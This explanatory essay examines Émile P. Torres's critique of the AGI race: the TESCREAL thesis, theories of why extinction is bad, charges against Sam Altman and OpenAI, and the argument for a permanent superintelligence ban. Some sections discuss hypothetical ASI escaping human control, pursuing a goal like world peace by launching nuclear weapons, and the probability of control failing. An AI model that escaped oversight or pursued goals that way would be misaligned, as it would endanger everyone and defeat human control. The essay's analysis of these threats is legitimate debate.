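# Émile P. Torres on the AGI race, AI companies and regulation

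## Who is Émile Torres, and how did they come to oppose building AGI?

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who studies human extinction and opposes the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Data & Society's profile *Émile P. Torres* lists four books, a 2023 doctorate from Leibniz Universität Hannover and a postdoctoral post at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. For about the first ten years of their career, Torres belonged to the movements they now blame for the race to build AGI.

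Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as humans at every important cognitive task. Companies have their own definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*). Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People in AI safety try to keep very capable AI under control or acting on the goals its makers intended. People in AI ethics work on the harms AI does now, such as bias, labour exploitation and surveillance.

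### From believer to critic

Torres used to identify as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn humans into posthumans, a different kind of being that would succeed us, such as minds uploaded to computers. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

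During this period Torres published *The End* (2016), about religious and secular ideas of the apocalypse. *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), also by Torres, introduces existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects. Torres also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology.

Torres's books are a matter of record, but the account of the break comes mostly from their own later statements. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Tom Midlane, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres recalled having been a "true believer" who worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and turned down a contract to have their body frozen after death mainly because it cost too much. Torres then spent three or four months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk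 in Cambridge. They left feeling that something was wrong, though they remarked that one might have expected the stay to strengthen their faith. They did not tell Midlane what had caused the feeling. They first criticized longtermism publicly at the end of 2019.

Torres also says that the Future of Life Institute ousted them and took their writing off its website after they turned against techno-optimism and towards ideas such as a moratorium on AI. This is only Torres's side of the dispute. The institute later moved some way in the same direction when it called in 2023 for all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

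Torres's history of the idea of extinction, *Human Extinction*, appeared the same year. Torres argues there, and again in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), that until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West thought humanity could go extinct. Most people believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete order of creation from which no link could go missing, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. Philosophers therefore had little reason to ask whether extinction would be bad. Torres thinks longtermists and transhumanists have dominated the discussion since it began in earnest about twenty years ago.

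### The TESCREAL thesis

In late 2022 Torres began working with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former Google researcher who founded the research institute DAIR. During that collaboration Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres treats the first four as versions of one idea. The extropians formed the first organised movement of modern transhumanists, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to advance faster than humans can comprehend, and cosmists want to re-engineer the universe as well as the human species. Rationalism here means the community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve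 human reasoning. According to Torres, effective altruism applied the rationalists' methods to ethics, and longtermism began when some effective altruists calculated how many people might exist in the future.

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They claim that the seven movements share founders, members and a vision of the future in which enormous numbers of posthumans colonise space and live free of disease and scarcity. In this vision, AGI is the way to get there. Torres writes in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* that once AGI becomes superintelligent, humanity could delegate the task of engineering paradise to it. People who believed in this future then founded and funded companies to build AGI. One of Torres's examples is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory) who also co-founded the Cambridge centre and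 the Future of Life Institute.

The paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, also traces the values behind the AGI goal to Anglo-American eugenics and objects that nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement. Some of the historical links are easy to confirm. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But this history does not show what an engineer at an AI company believes today. For that, Torres relies on statements by particular people, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who listed among the existential risks a future in which less intellectually talented people have more children than others.

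Torres has varied in how much of the AGI race they attribute to ideology. The Truthdig essay says that profit drives Microsoft and Google, that ideology is the other part of the explanation, and that longtermists were "partly" behind the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. Two years later, Torres told Midlane that the AI companies came into existence "almost entirely" because of these utopian ideologies. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if believers started the laboratories and investors seeking a return paid for their growth. The evidence about founders and early funders supports the first part of that account much better than it supports any claim about why the spending continues.

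Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) is the best-known criticism of the idea and appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the term describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common ground would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

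Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without wanting to become or create a posthuman. Brennan adds that Torres considers the movement dangerous largely because of thought experiments, with little evidence that anyone follows them to their conclusions. Most people who work on AI risk expect advanced AI within decades and are not pursuing a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of digital people. Brennan also objects that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and criticises Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would permit military strikes, but does not explain how a moratorium would hold without some threat of force.

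Torres answers the charge of lumping different camps together by calling the quarrel between "doomers", who expect AGI to destroy us, and accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible, a "family dispute". In a line that DAIR quotes, Torres calls the two camps' visions of the future "more or less identical". Torres has since illustrated the point with an imagined Silicon Valley party. The guests disagree about whether humans should upload their minds or make way for machines, and about whether to wait until someone can make ASI safe, but they all want posthumans to fill the universe.

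This argument works for Yudkowsky and Andreessen, whose common ground Brennan had already conceded. It doesn't cover effective altruists who fear AI and don't want posthumans, and Torres's own definitions make that case harder to dismiss. The Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. A person who gives to malaria charities and reads rationalist blogs would count under the second definition. Sharing a picture of the distant future also doesn't make the camps interchangeable now, because one wants to halt the research and the other wants to speed it up.

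### Would extinction be bad, and why?

Torres rejects the longtermists' picture of the future and also disagrees with them about what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025) explains this second disagreement most fully in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, published in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*. The paper distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, a difference like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

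On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. The absence of humans afterwards adds nothing, since nobody is left for it to harm. Further-loss views count both the harm done in dying out and what the world loses once humans are gone.

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only the second war destroys the whole human future. An equivalence theorist thinks the last 1% of deaths are as bad as any other 1%, and that the harm stops increasing after the last death.

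L can be very large. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, which is more than 60,000 for each person now alive. Longtermists who include digital people in computer simulations estimate at least 10^58. With numbers this large, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a great deal of present suffering. Torres cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead's conclusion that, other things equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the far future.

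Suppose an ASI kills everyone within a week. Equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists would both condemn this. Equivalence theorists object to the more than eight billion early deaths and the terror that goes with them. Torres adds that people who knew the whole species was ending would suffer in ways that no ordinary disaster causes, since nobody could console them with the thought that life goes on. Further-loss theorists agree with all of this, and those who are longtermists usually think the loss of future generations is far worse.

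Equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists disagree when the ASI uses no violence. Torres imagines one that persuades everybody, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists have no objection to this, while further-loss theorists still see a disaster, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the ASI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves about whether death can harm a person who never feels it coming.

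Torres is, "with some qualifications", an equivalence theorist. They admit some sympathy for particular further-loss views and for the arguments of philosophers who think a world without humans would be better, though Torres does not share that conclusion. Torres is also "quite skeptical" of the arguments that an ASI would kill us, and uses the scenario only to compare the theories. Their position still gives strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe, without appealing to trillions of unborn people.

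The same journal published a hostile reply in 2026. Its author complains that Torres declares the subject neglected without reviewing the literature, and reports 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". A count of search results is weak evidence, and the author names no earlier framework that serves the same purpose. The author also accuses Torres of falling for an exotic threat with little evidence behind it, although Torres had explicitly said they did not endorse the scenario. The objection to Torres's labels is more convincing. Torres applies the phrase "digital eugenics" to a paper by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who asked what kind of artificial successor might preserve something of human value if our extinction were already imminent and irreversible, and did not propose replacing anyone. None of these objections affects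 the distinction between the equivalence and further-loss views, and the author allows that the overview may be useful as an introduction.

So far "extinction" has meant the end of Homo sapiens, but many longtermists use the word differently. Torres therefore distinguishes terminal from final extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out, whether or not posthumans succeed it. It would happen if an ASI killed every human and went on running. Final extinction also requires that our species leave no posthuman successors, as would be the case if a pandemic killed everyone before such beings existed.

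Torres argues that people in the TESCREAL movement ultimately care about final extinction, not terminal extinction. The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, count as "human" any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, biological or not. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an ASI that killed us. Most people in the movement would still call a world left to a mindless machine a catastrophe, because they want successors who are conscious or otherwise matter morally.

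In the 2023 article, Torres goes further and writes that, for these thinkers, the disappearance of our species would be "a cause for rejoicing" if it left the right successors. Torres is more careful in the bioethics paper, granting that someone with the broad definition could still regard the killing of eight billion people as a horrible catastrophe. A broad definition of "human" shows what a person hopes will last, but not whether they would accept the end of Homo sapiens, or by what means. Torres needs evidence on that point to call such a person a pro-extinctionist, Torres's term for anyone who thinks our species should die out. The term also covers pessimists and radical environmentalists who want no successors at all, but Torres's main target is the version found in the technology industry, in which posthumans replace us. Torres counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its supporters.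 The equivalence view also complicates the charge, because it implies there would be nothing bad about a handover to machines that everyone freely chose and nobody suffered from.

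## What does Torres accuse OpenAI, Sam Altman and the other AI companies of?

Torres makes two main accusations. Torres says the companies are reckless because they are building AGI even though their own leaders have said it might kill everyone. Torres also says that Altman is a pro-extinctionist, and that even his best hope for the future would mean the end of our species.

### Recklessness

Torres supported the charge of recklessness with a thought experiment in the Truthdig essay *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, published in early 2024. Tom, a neighbour and amateur chemist, tells Torres that his latest experiment might help to cure cancer. He also calculates that if it fails, there is a reasonable chance of an explosion that levels the apartment complex. Torres calls the emergency services. The police search Tom's apartment, confiscate his equipment and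 take him in for questioning.

Torres puts OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI in Tom's position, and cites their leaders' statements as evidence. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and said in 2023 that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, expected AGI by default to treat people the way people treat animals when they build a highway, without hatred but also without asking permission. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Musk called AI "one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization". Shane Legg, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, said of making such machines safe, "We have no idea how to solve this problem." In May 2023 Altman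 and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also signed a one-sentence statement, which Torres discusses elsewhere, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Some of these statements are much more damaging than others. Amodei said only that the disaster was possible, which is compatible with a very small chance. Musk did not mention extinction in the line Torres quotes, and Legg was describing the state of a research field before he ran a company. Altman once said that AI would probably kill us all, but his audience laughed and he may have been joking. Tom, by contrast, has calculated that he has a reasonable chance of killing his neighbours. The size of the risk matters, because people impose small risks of death on strangers whenever they drive.

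Torres is sceptical that AGI would kill everyone and cares more about the harm AI companies have already done, but thinks the argument should move sceptics too. You would call the police even if you suspected Tom of lying or being deluded. If a driver told you there might be a bomb under the car, you would demand to get out whether or not you believed it.

Torres conflates two arguments. The first is that a person who believes their work might kill you, and carries on regardless, does something wrong even if the belief is false. This only shows that the person has behaved badly, since fearing an experiment doesn't make it dangerous. To show that the work should stop, Torres needs the second argument, that an expert's warning gives outsiders some reason to think the danger is real. How much reason depends on how reliable such warnings have been. Torres acknowledges that scientists have several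 times announced a world-destroying technology and nothing came of it, but calls this irrelevant.

A doubtful warning is enough to justify searching Tom's apartment, but in Torres's story the police confiscate the equipment only after an investigation. The thought experiment therefore makes a good case for requiring AI companies to undergo inspection by outsiders who can halt their work. Torres goes further and demands that the companies either show "right now" that their systems are "completely safe" or stop trying to build them. No aircraft or medicine would pass that test. Gebru and Torres have also argued that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety, so in practice Torres is demanding that the companies stop.

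The companies usually reply that if one of them stopped, the danger would remain because its rivals would carry on. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's plan for its next phase, Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026) write that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". They want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading projects and slow them down when needed. They add that making AI safe is a hard research problem, and that their researchers will need capable AI systems to solve it. On this view, a company that stopped would also give up some of its safety research.

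So far Tom has no rivals. Suppose that another chemist, Ann, is running the same experiment on the floor below. If Tom stops and Ann doesn't, the building may still explode. Tom can defend carrying on only if his involvement makes an explosion less likely, perhaps because he is more careful and shares his precautions with her. If the chance of an explosion is 10% with Ann working alone, he has a case if his involvement lowers it to 8%, but not if Ann hurries to beat him and it rises to 12%. Altman and Pachocki give no such estimate for OpenAI. Torres, who has called Altman a major reason the race began and sped up, would presumably say that OpenAI has raised the risk.

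Either way, the other tenants should report both chemists to the police. Competition is a reason for one company not to stop alone, but it is no reason for governments to let all of them continue, and Torres addresses the demand to all of them. OpenAI accepts part of this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He does not say what OpenAI would do if the others refused. If he is sincere about the danger, he has a duty at least to press for an agreement that would bind everyone, and to accept one even if it makes OpenAI lose its lead.

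### Is Altman a pro-extinctionist?

In spring 2026 Torres turned from the bad outcome Altman describes to the good one. In the Truthdig essay *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres wrote, "Let's not mince words: Altman is a pro-extinctionist". *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), published in *The Nation* that July, repeated much of the argument.

The main evidence is Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge*, in which he guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into an evolutionary branch, or work out how to merge with the machines. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. As Arena Magazine explains, it then becomes inactive but is not necessarily deleted. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In 2016 he had told *The New Yorker* that in the "full-on-crazy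 version" we upload our brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." In 2018 he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve brains for later uploading. In 2026 he told *The New Yorker* that his definition of winning is that people "crazy uplevel".

Torres argues from these remarks that Altman's best case is also an extinction. On Torres's reading, Altman thinks that humans and ASI will fight over who dominates unless they form "one team". An ASI cannot become a biological human, so the humans would have to become digital. Digital people would be a different species from us, so Homo sapiens would no longer exist if everyone became digital.

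Much of this depends on treating forecasts as wishes. Altman introduces the bootloader line with "My guess is", and he hopes humanity won't fade away. He thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, and he prefers a merge to the conflict he would otherwise expect. A doctor who recommends amputating a gangrenous leg isn't in favour of amputation. Altman has less of an excuse than the doctor, since he runs one of the companies building the machines he warns about. That makes him reckless, as Torres had already argued, but it doesn't show that he wants our species to end. Torres's best evidence is Altman's remark about uploading, "I'd love that", which does express a wish.

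Altman also had several kinds of merge in mind. His post gives two examples, plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and neither would end the species. Torres says the chatbot example is not a true merge and concludes that Altman must mean something more radical. But the merge Altman is now funding would leave people in their bodies. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported in January 2026 that he and OpenAI were backing Merge Labs, a company with $252 million to connect brains to computers.

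Torres might answer that devices of this kind eventually lead to replacement. In the Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, they call the aim of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, "extinctionism" because it takes us towards a world that posthumans dominate. But in *The Nation* Torres accepts cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease because these improve humans without turning them into something else. Torres does not say at what point a brain implant would go from improving humans to turning them into something else.

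If everyone uploaded their minds, Homo sapiens would die out, which in Torres's terms would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If only some people uploaded, the species would carry on. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the people who uploaded would not survive in either case. Torres reasons that anyone could copy an uploaded mind, but one person can't be in France and China at the same time, or both alive and dead, so the upload must be someone else. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a very sophisticated form of suicide. Parfit, by contrast, concluded from cases of duplication that a copy might preserve what matters in survival even if it isn't strictly the same person. If Torres is right, everyone would die if everyone uploaded. Altman wants to upload himself, so he evidently disagrees. He may be mistaken about what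 would survive, but he isn't hoping for everyone's death.

Altman's Nectome sign-up is weaker evidence than Torres suggests. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*, people paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, noted that the service was not yet for sale. Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* reports that the founder later called the depositors "early supporters" of his research and said he had not promised or even offered them anything. Altman does seem to have been serious about the idea. He said at the time, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). But this was a plan for his own brain, which is little evidence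 that he wants the same for everyone else.

Torres's worst error concerns the word "enslaved". In the Truthdig essay, Torres says Altman predicts that ASI and the people who have merged with it will enslave everyone who declines to merge. The word does not appear in "The Merge" but comes from the 2016 interview, where Altman said that any version without a merge would have conflict: "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was talking about a future in which nobody merges, and he thought either side might win. He said nothing about people who stay biological while others upload. In *The Nation*, Torres at first reports both possible outcomes, but by the end claims that "by Altman's own account, we will be enslaved and then eliminated", and that this is his best-case scenario. Altman's best case was a merge, which he thought would prevent enslavement.

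Altman's recent statements suggest otherwise, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres treats this as an attempt to reassure the public that contradicts Altman's earlier statements. But Altman was mainly talking about employment. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that in the same post he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. Someone could believe that and still expect uploaded minds to eventually take humanity's place.

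The June plan is more relevant, because in it Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that powerful AI must stay under human control. Altman also said in an August interview, covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), that people should "deeply control the future". He has commercial reasons to say such things. Torres could also reply that transhumanists often count posthumans as "human", so a promise about humans or people may not be a promise about Homo sapiens. That is a good reason to ask Altman what he means by those words, but it isn't evidence that he includes posthumans.

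Others have stated the view Torres attributes to Altman much more plainly. Two of them had already appeared in Truthdig. The computer scientist Richard Sutton grants that AI might "displace us from existence" and says we should not resist, and the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should "engineer our extinction" to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. In a call for papers on Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism, Torres names Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page, but not Altman, among those who have endorsed it or something similar.

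Torres was also less sure about Altman in a 2025 newsletter, which Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025) quotes at length. Torres wrote that Altman's wish to upload himself was "kind of" a form of pro-extinctionism, and that "my guess" was that Altman wouldn't object to digital posthumans taking over. The newsletter also describes a milder position, extinction neutralism, on which it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans exist. Torres thought Altman was at least a neutralist. This view fits Altman's statements better than the 2026 verdict does, though it is still a guess. The main new evidence since then is Altman's "crazy uplevel" remark, which doesn't show what he wants for people who would rather stay as they are.

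### Who would get into the digital utopia?

Torres's equivalence view leaves no objection to a painless extinction that everyone freely chose, so much depends on whether people would have a choice. Torres thinks most people would refuse to become digital brains, and that most would never be offered the chance anyway. The billionaires who would control ASI already live in gated communities and own bunkers, and Torres sees no reason why they would let the poor join them in the cloud. Torres describes the people left out as the 99% in Truthdig and as the 99.9% in *The Nation*. Torres also cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks billionaires want to upload themselves to escape a world they are destroying.

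Altman says he wants the opposite and promises to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI's June plan includes a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. So far the company has grown by giving many people access, and Torres's own article gives ChatGPT 900 million weekly users. But access to a chatbot doesn't show who could afford an upload, if anyone ever sells one, and wide access would not settle who owns the computers. Torres also raises the question of ownership, which is a better objection than the one about gated communities. An uploaded person would depend on the hardware's owner for everything, and Torres imagines immortal autocrats torturing digital prisoners who never age.

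Torres regards an upload as only a copy. On this view, nobody can live forever by uploading, so people shut out of the cloud would not be missing that chance. They would have to worry instead about living under whoever, or whatever, was running the cloud.

### Does using chatbots prepare people for the merge?

Torres thinks people are already merging with AI in ordinary life. In Torres's view, students who hand their critical thinking to AI are making it part of their own minds, and suddenly losing it might feel like a reversible kind of brain damage. Torres cites one study in which more than half of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and others in which six in ten teachers delegated grading to it. Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers use AI for companionship, and another survey found that 28% of Americans have had an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. When Torres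 asked a class of 350 students at Case Western Reserve whether they knew of someone in the class who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands.

These figures show that many people use AI for things they used to do themselves or with each other, but they are a poor measure of dependence. Two-thirds of a class could all know about the same few students who cheat. A teacher who delegates some grading may still check the results, so Torres's claim that there is "no human in the loop at all" doesn't follow. A teenager who has chatted to an AI companion once or twice may not rely on it.

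Torres also claims that all this use is conditioning people to accept a world run by digital beings. Torres thinks Altman encourages this idea by comparing the energy needed to train an AI with the food a person eats in the twenty years it takes to get smart. Altman has also written "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", borrowing the linguist Emily Bender's phrase for a system that strings words together by probability. If people are only biological language models, replacing them with AI would be like one generation following another. The surveys Torres cites measure how much people use AI, and do not show that users have become more willing to be replaced.

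Altman has shared some of Torres's concern about dependence on technology. He wrote in 2017 that the merge of humans and machines had already started, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He said he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and was angry and unhappy more often, and he expected "attention hacking" to be the sugar epidemic of his generation.

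But this kind of merge leaves people biological. Torres has to use "merge" to mean uploading when arguing that Altman's best case is extinction, but relying on a chatbot when arguing that the process is under way. In spring 2026 Torres said close friendship with a chatbot was not a true merge, but by July was citing AI companions as evidence that the merge had begun.

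## Why does Torres want a permanent ban on superintelligence and not a pause?

Torres wants a permanent ban because they think nobody could keep a superintelligence under control forever, however much time a pause gave safety researchers to prepare.

### From a pause to a permanent ban

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), written before they publicly broke with longtermism, Torres accused the sceptic Michael Shermer of misunderstanding AI safety research. Torres still took the threat seriously after the break. In August 2022 they asked readers of *The Washington Post* to imagine a superintelligence told to establish world peace. It might launch every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people, and if its makers had ruled that out, it might have another plan. According to Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human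 Extinction*, Torres concluded that AI research must slow down or pause, and that governments should impose this if researchers wouldn't.

Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause. Torres criticized it in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, saying that longtermists had "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", that billionaires had bought into it, and that the same people were now panicking about the speed of progress. Like many AI ethics critics, Torres also complained that the letter ignored the harm companies had already done. None of these objections to the letter's backers and omissions is a reason not to pause.

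Later in 2023, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres wrote that they had recently found the arguments for extinction "somewhat convincing" but now thought nobody had a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions was bacteria that multiply in the atmosphere, hide in everyone's blood and kill us all at the same moment. Some people reply that a superintelligence could do things that would look like magic to us. Torres answered that if we allow magic, anything might happen, including nothing bad. They also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. By that reasoning, they argued, you should stop sneezing if somebody tells you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe.

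Torres was still sceptical about the danger in early 2024, when they used the thought experiment about the neighbour to demand that the companies prove their systems safe or stop. But in autumn 2025 Torres reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and agreed with them that an uncontrollable ASI "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". Torres also called for a permanent ban in that review, published in Truthdig as *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In a bioethics paper from the same year, Torres was more sceptical. Torres's demands have therefore become stricter while their view of the danger has gone back and forth.

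### The argument

Torres's argument in the review has three premises:

1. An ASI that escaped human control would probably kill everyone.
2. Nobody can keep a system that constantly rewrites itself under control for ever.
3. An ASI that did stay under control would serve people who want posthumans to replace us.

If all three are true, our species probably dies out whether or not anyone manages to control the ASI.

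Torres supports the first premise by comparing us to ants, whose colonies we destroy to build roads. This shows that a powerful being can kill without malice. But people have built roads across most of the world and there are still plenty of ants. For the comparison to imply extinction, the ASI would have to want something that leaves no room for us, such as covering the planet with data centres. Torres also doesn't answer their own objection from 2023, that nobody can say how an AGI would cause our extinction. A reasonable answer is that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win, and we don't know what an ASI would want. Torres doesn't need to settle this, because a much smaller chance of extinction than "probably" would be enough to justify stopping.

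For the second premise, Torres relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He says a guarantee that every new version of a self-modifying system will be as safe as the last would be a "perpetual safety device", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The analogy illustrates his claim but doesn't prove it. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, and there is no known law that a self-modifying system must eventually escape control. The closest thing in computer science is Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe. But engineers don't need to check every possible program. They could try to build one that they can check, and have it reject any new version that fails.

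A better argument for the premise uses probability. Suppose each new version has a 0.1% chance of escaping control. The chance that 1,000 versions all stay safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and for 10,000 versions it is less than 0.01%. If the risk never falls, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. But suppose each safe version helps its makers halve the risk from the next one. Then the total risk is at most 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on, which never exceeds 0.2%.

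So the second premise depends on whether the risk would fall fast enough as the systems improved. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment, meaning getting an ASI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is "possible to solve in principle". Even if they are right, people may never solve it. Torres sees no reason to believe it is possible even in principle, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, shares part of the worry. In *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, Faisal (2026) quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself without human input. Wang left open whether people could control it if they imposed constraints.

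The same arithmetic applies to a ban. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Torres could reply that governments might get another chance to stop a project after a ban failed, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to prefer a ban while nobody knows how to make an ASI safe, but a much weaker reason to keep the ban if somebody finds out how.

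The third premise depends on who controls the ASI. A government that wanted to cure diseases and keep humans biological could use a controllable ASI to do both. Torres has evidence that some people running AI companies want a posthuman future, but this is a reason to keep ASI away from those people, not from everyone forever. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres adds that the companies never asked the public whether it wanted ASI. But if the public has a right to refuse ASI, it also has a right to agree to it. Only the second premise supports a permanent ban.

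### What would lift the halt?

Most others who want to stop the race would allow ASI under some conditions. PauseAI, a campaign group, keeps to lawful protest. The Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 whose first signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Arc, Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no end date. Stop AI, a civil resistance group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban, and Torres cited it with approval in the 2025 review.

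| Who | What they want to stop | What would lift the halt |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Research on the most advanced AI | Knowing how to build ASI safely |
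| Stop AI | General-purpose AI at or above the level of GPT-4 | Nothing |
| Torres | All efforts to build ASI | Nothing |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the institute's statement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stop AI thinks no safety measures could be adequate, because no experiment can prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction. This is true, but no experiment can prove that any technology will be safe forever. For now the conditions make little practical difference because nobody has met them, but they would matter if researchers announced that they had solved alignment. PauseAI and the institute would then have to decide whether to believe the researchers, while Stop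 AI and Torres would still want a ban.

Stop AI wants to ban much more than ASI, but in the review, Torres endorses only the permanent ban on ASI. The group wants governments to destroy existing models as capable as GPT-4 and to ban all AI-generated text, images, video and audio. It would cap the computation used to train a neural network at 10^25 operations at first and 10^12 later. It compares the lower cap to the speed of IBM's Watson computer, apparently confusing the total number of operations with the number per second. An ordinary laptop can do 10^12 operations in about a second, so the lower cap would rule out almost every useful neural network.

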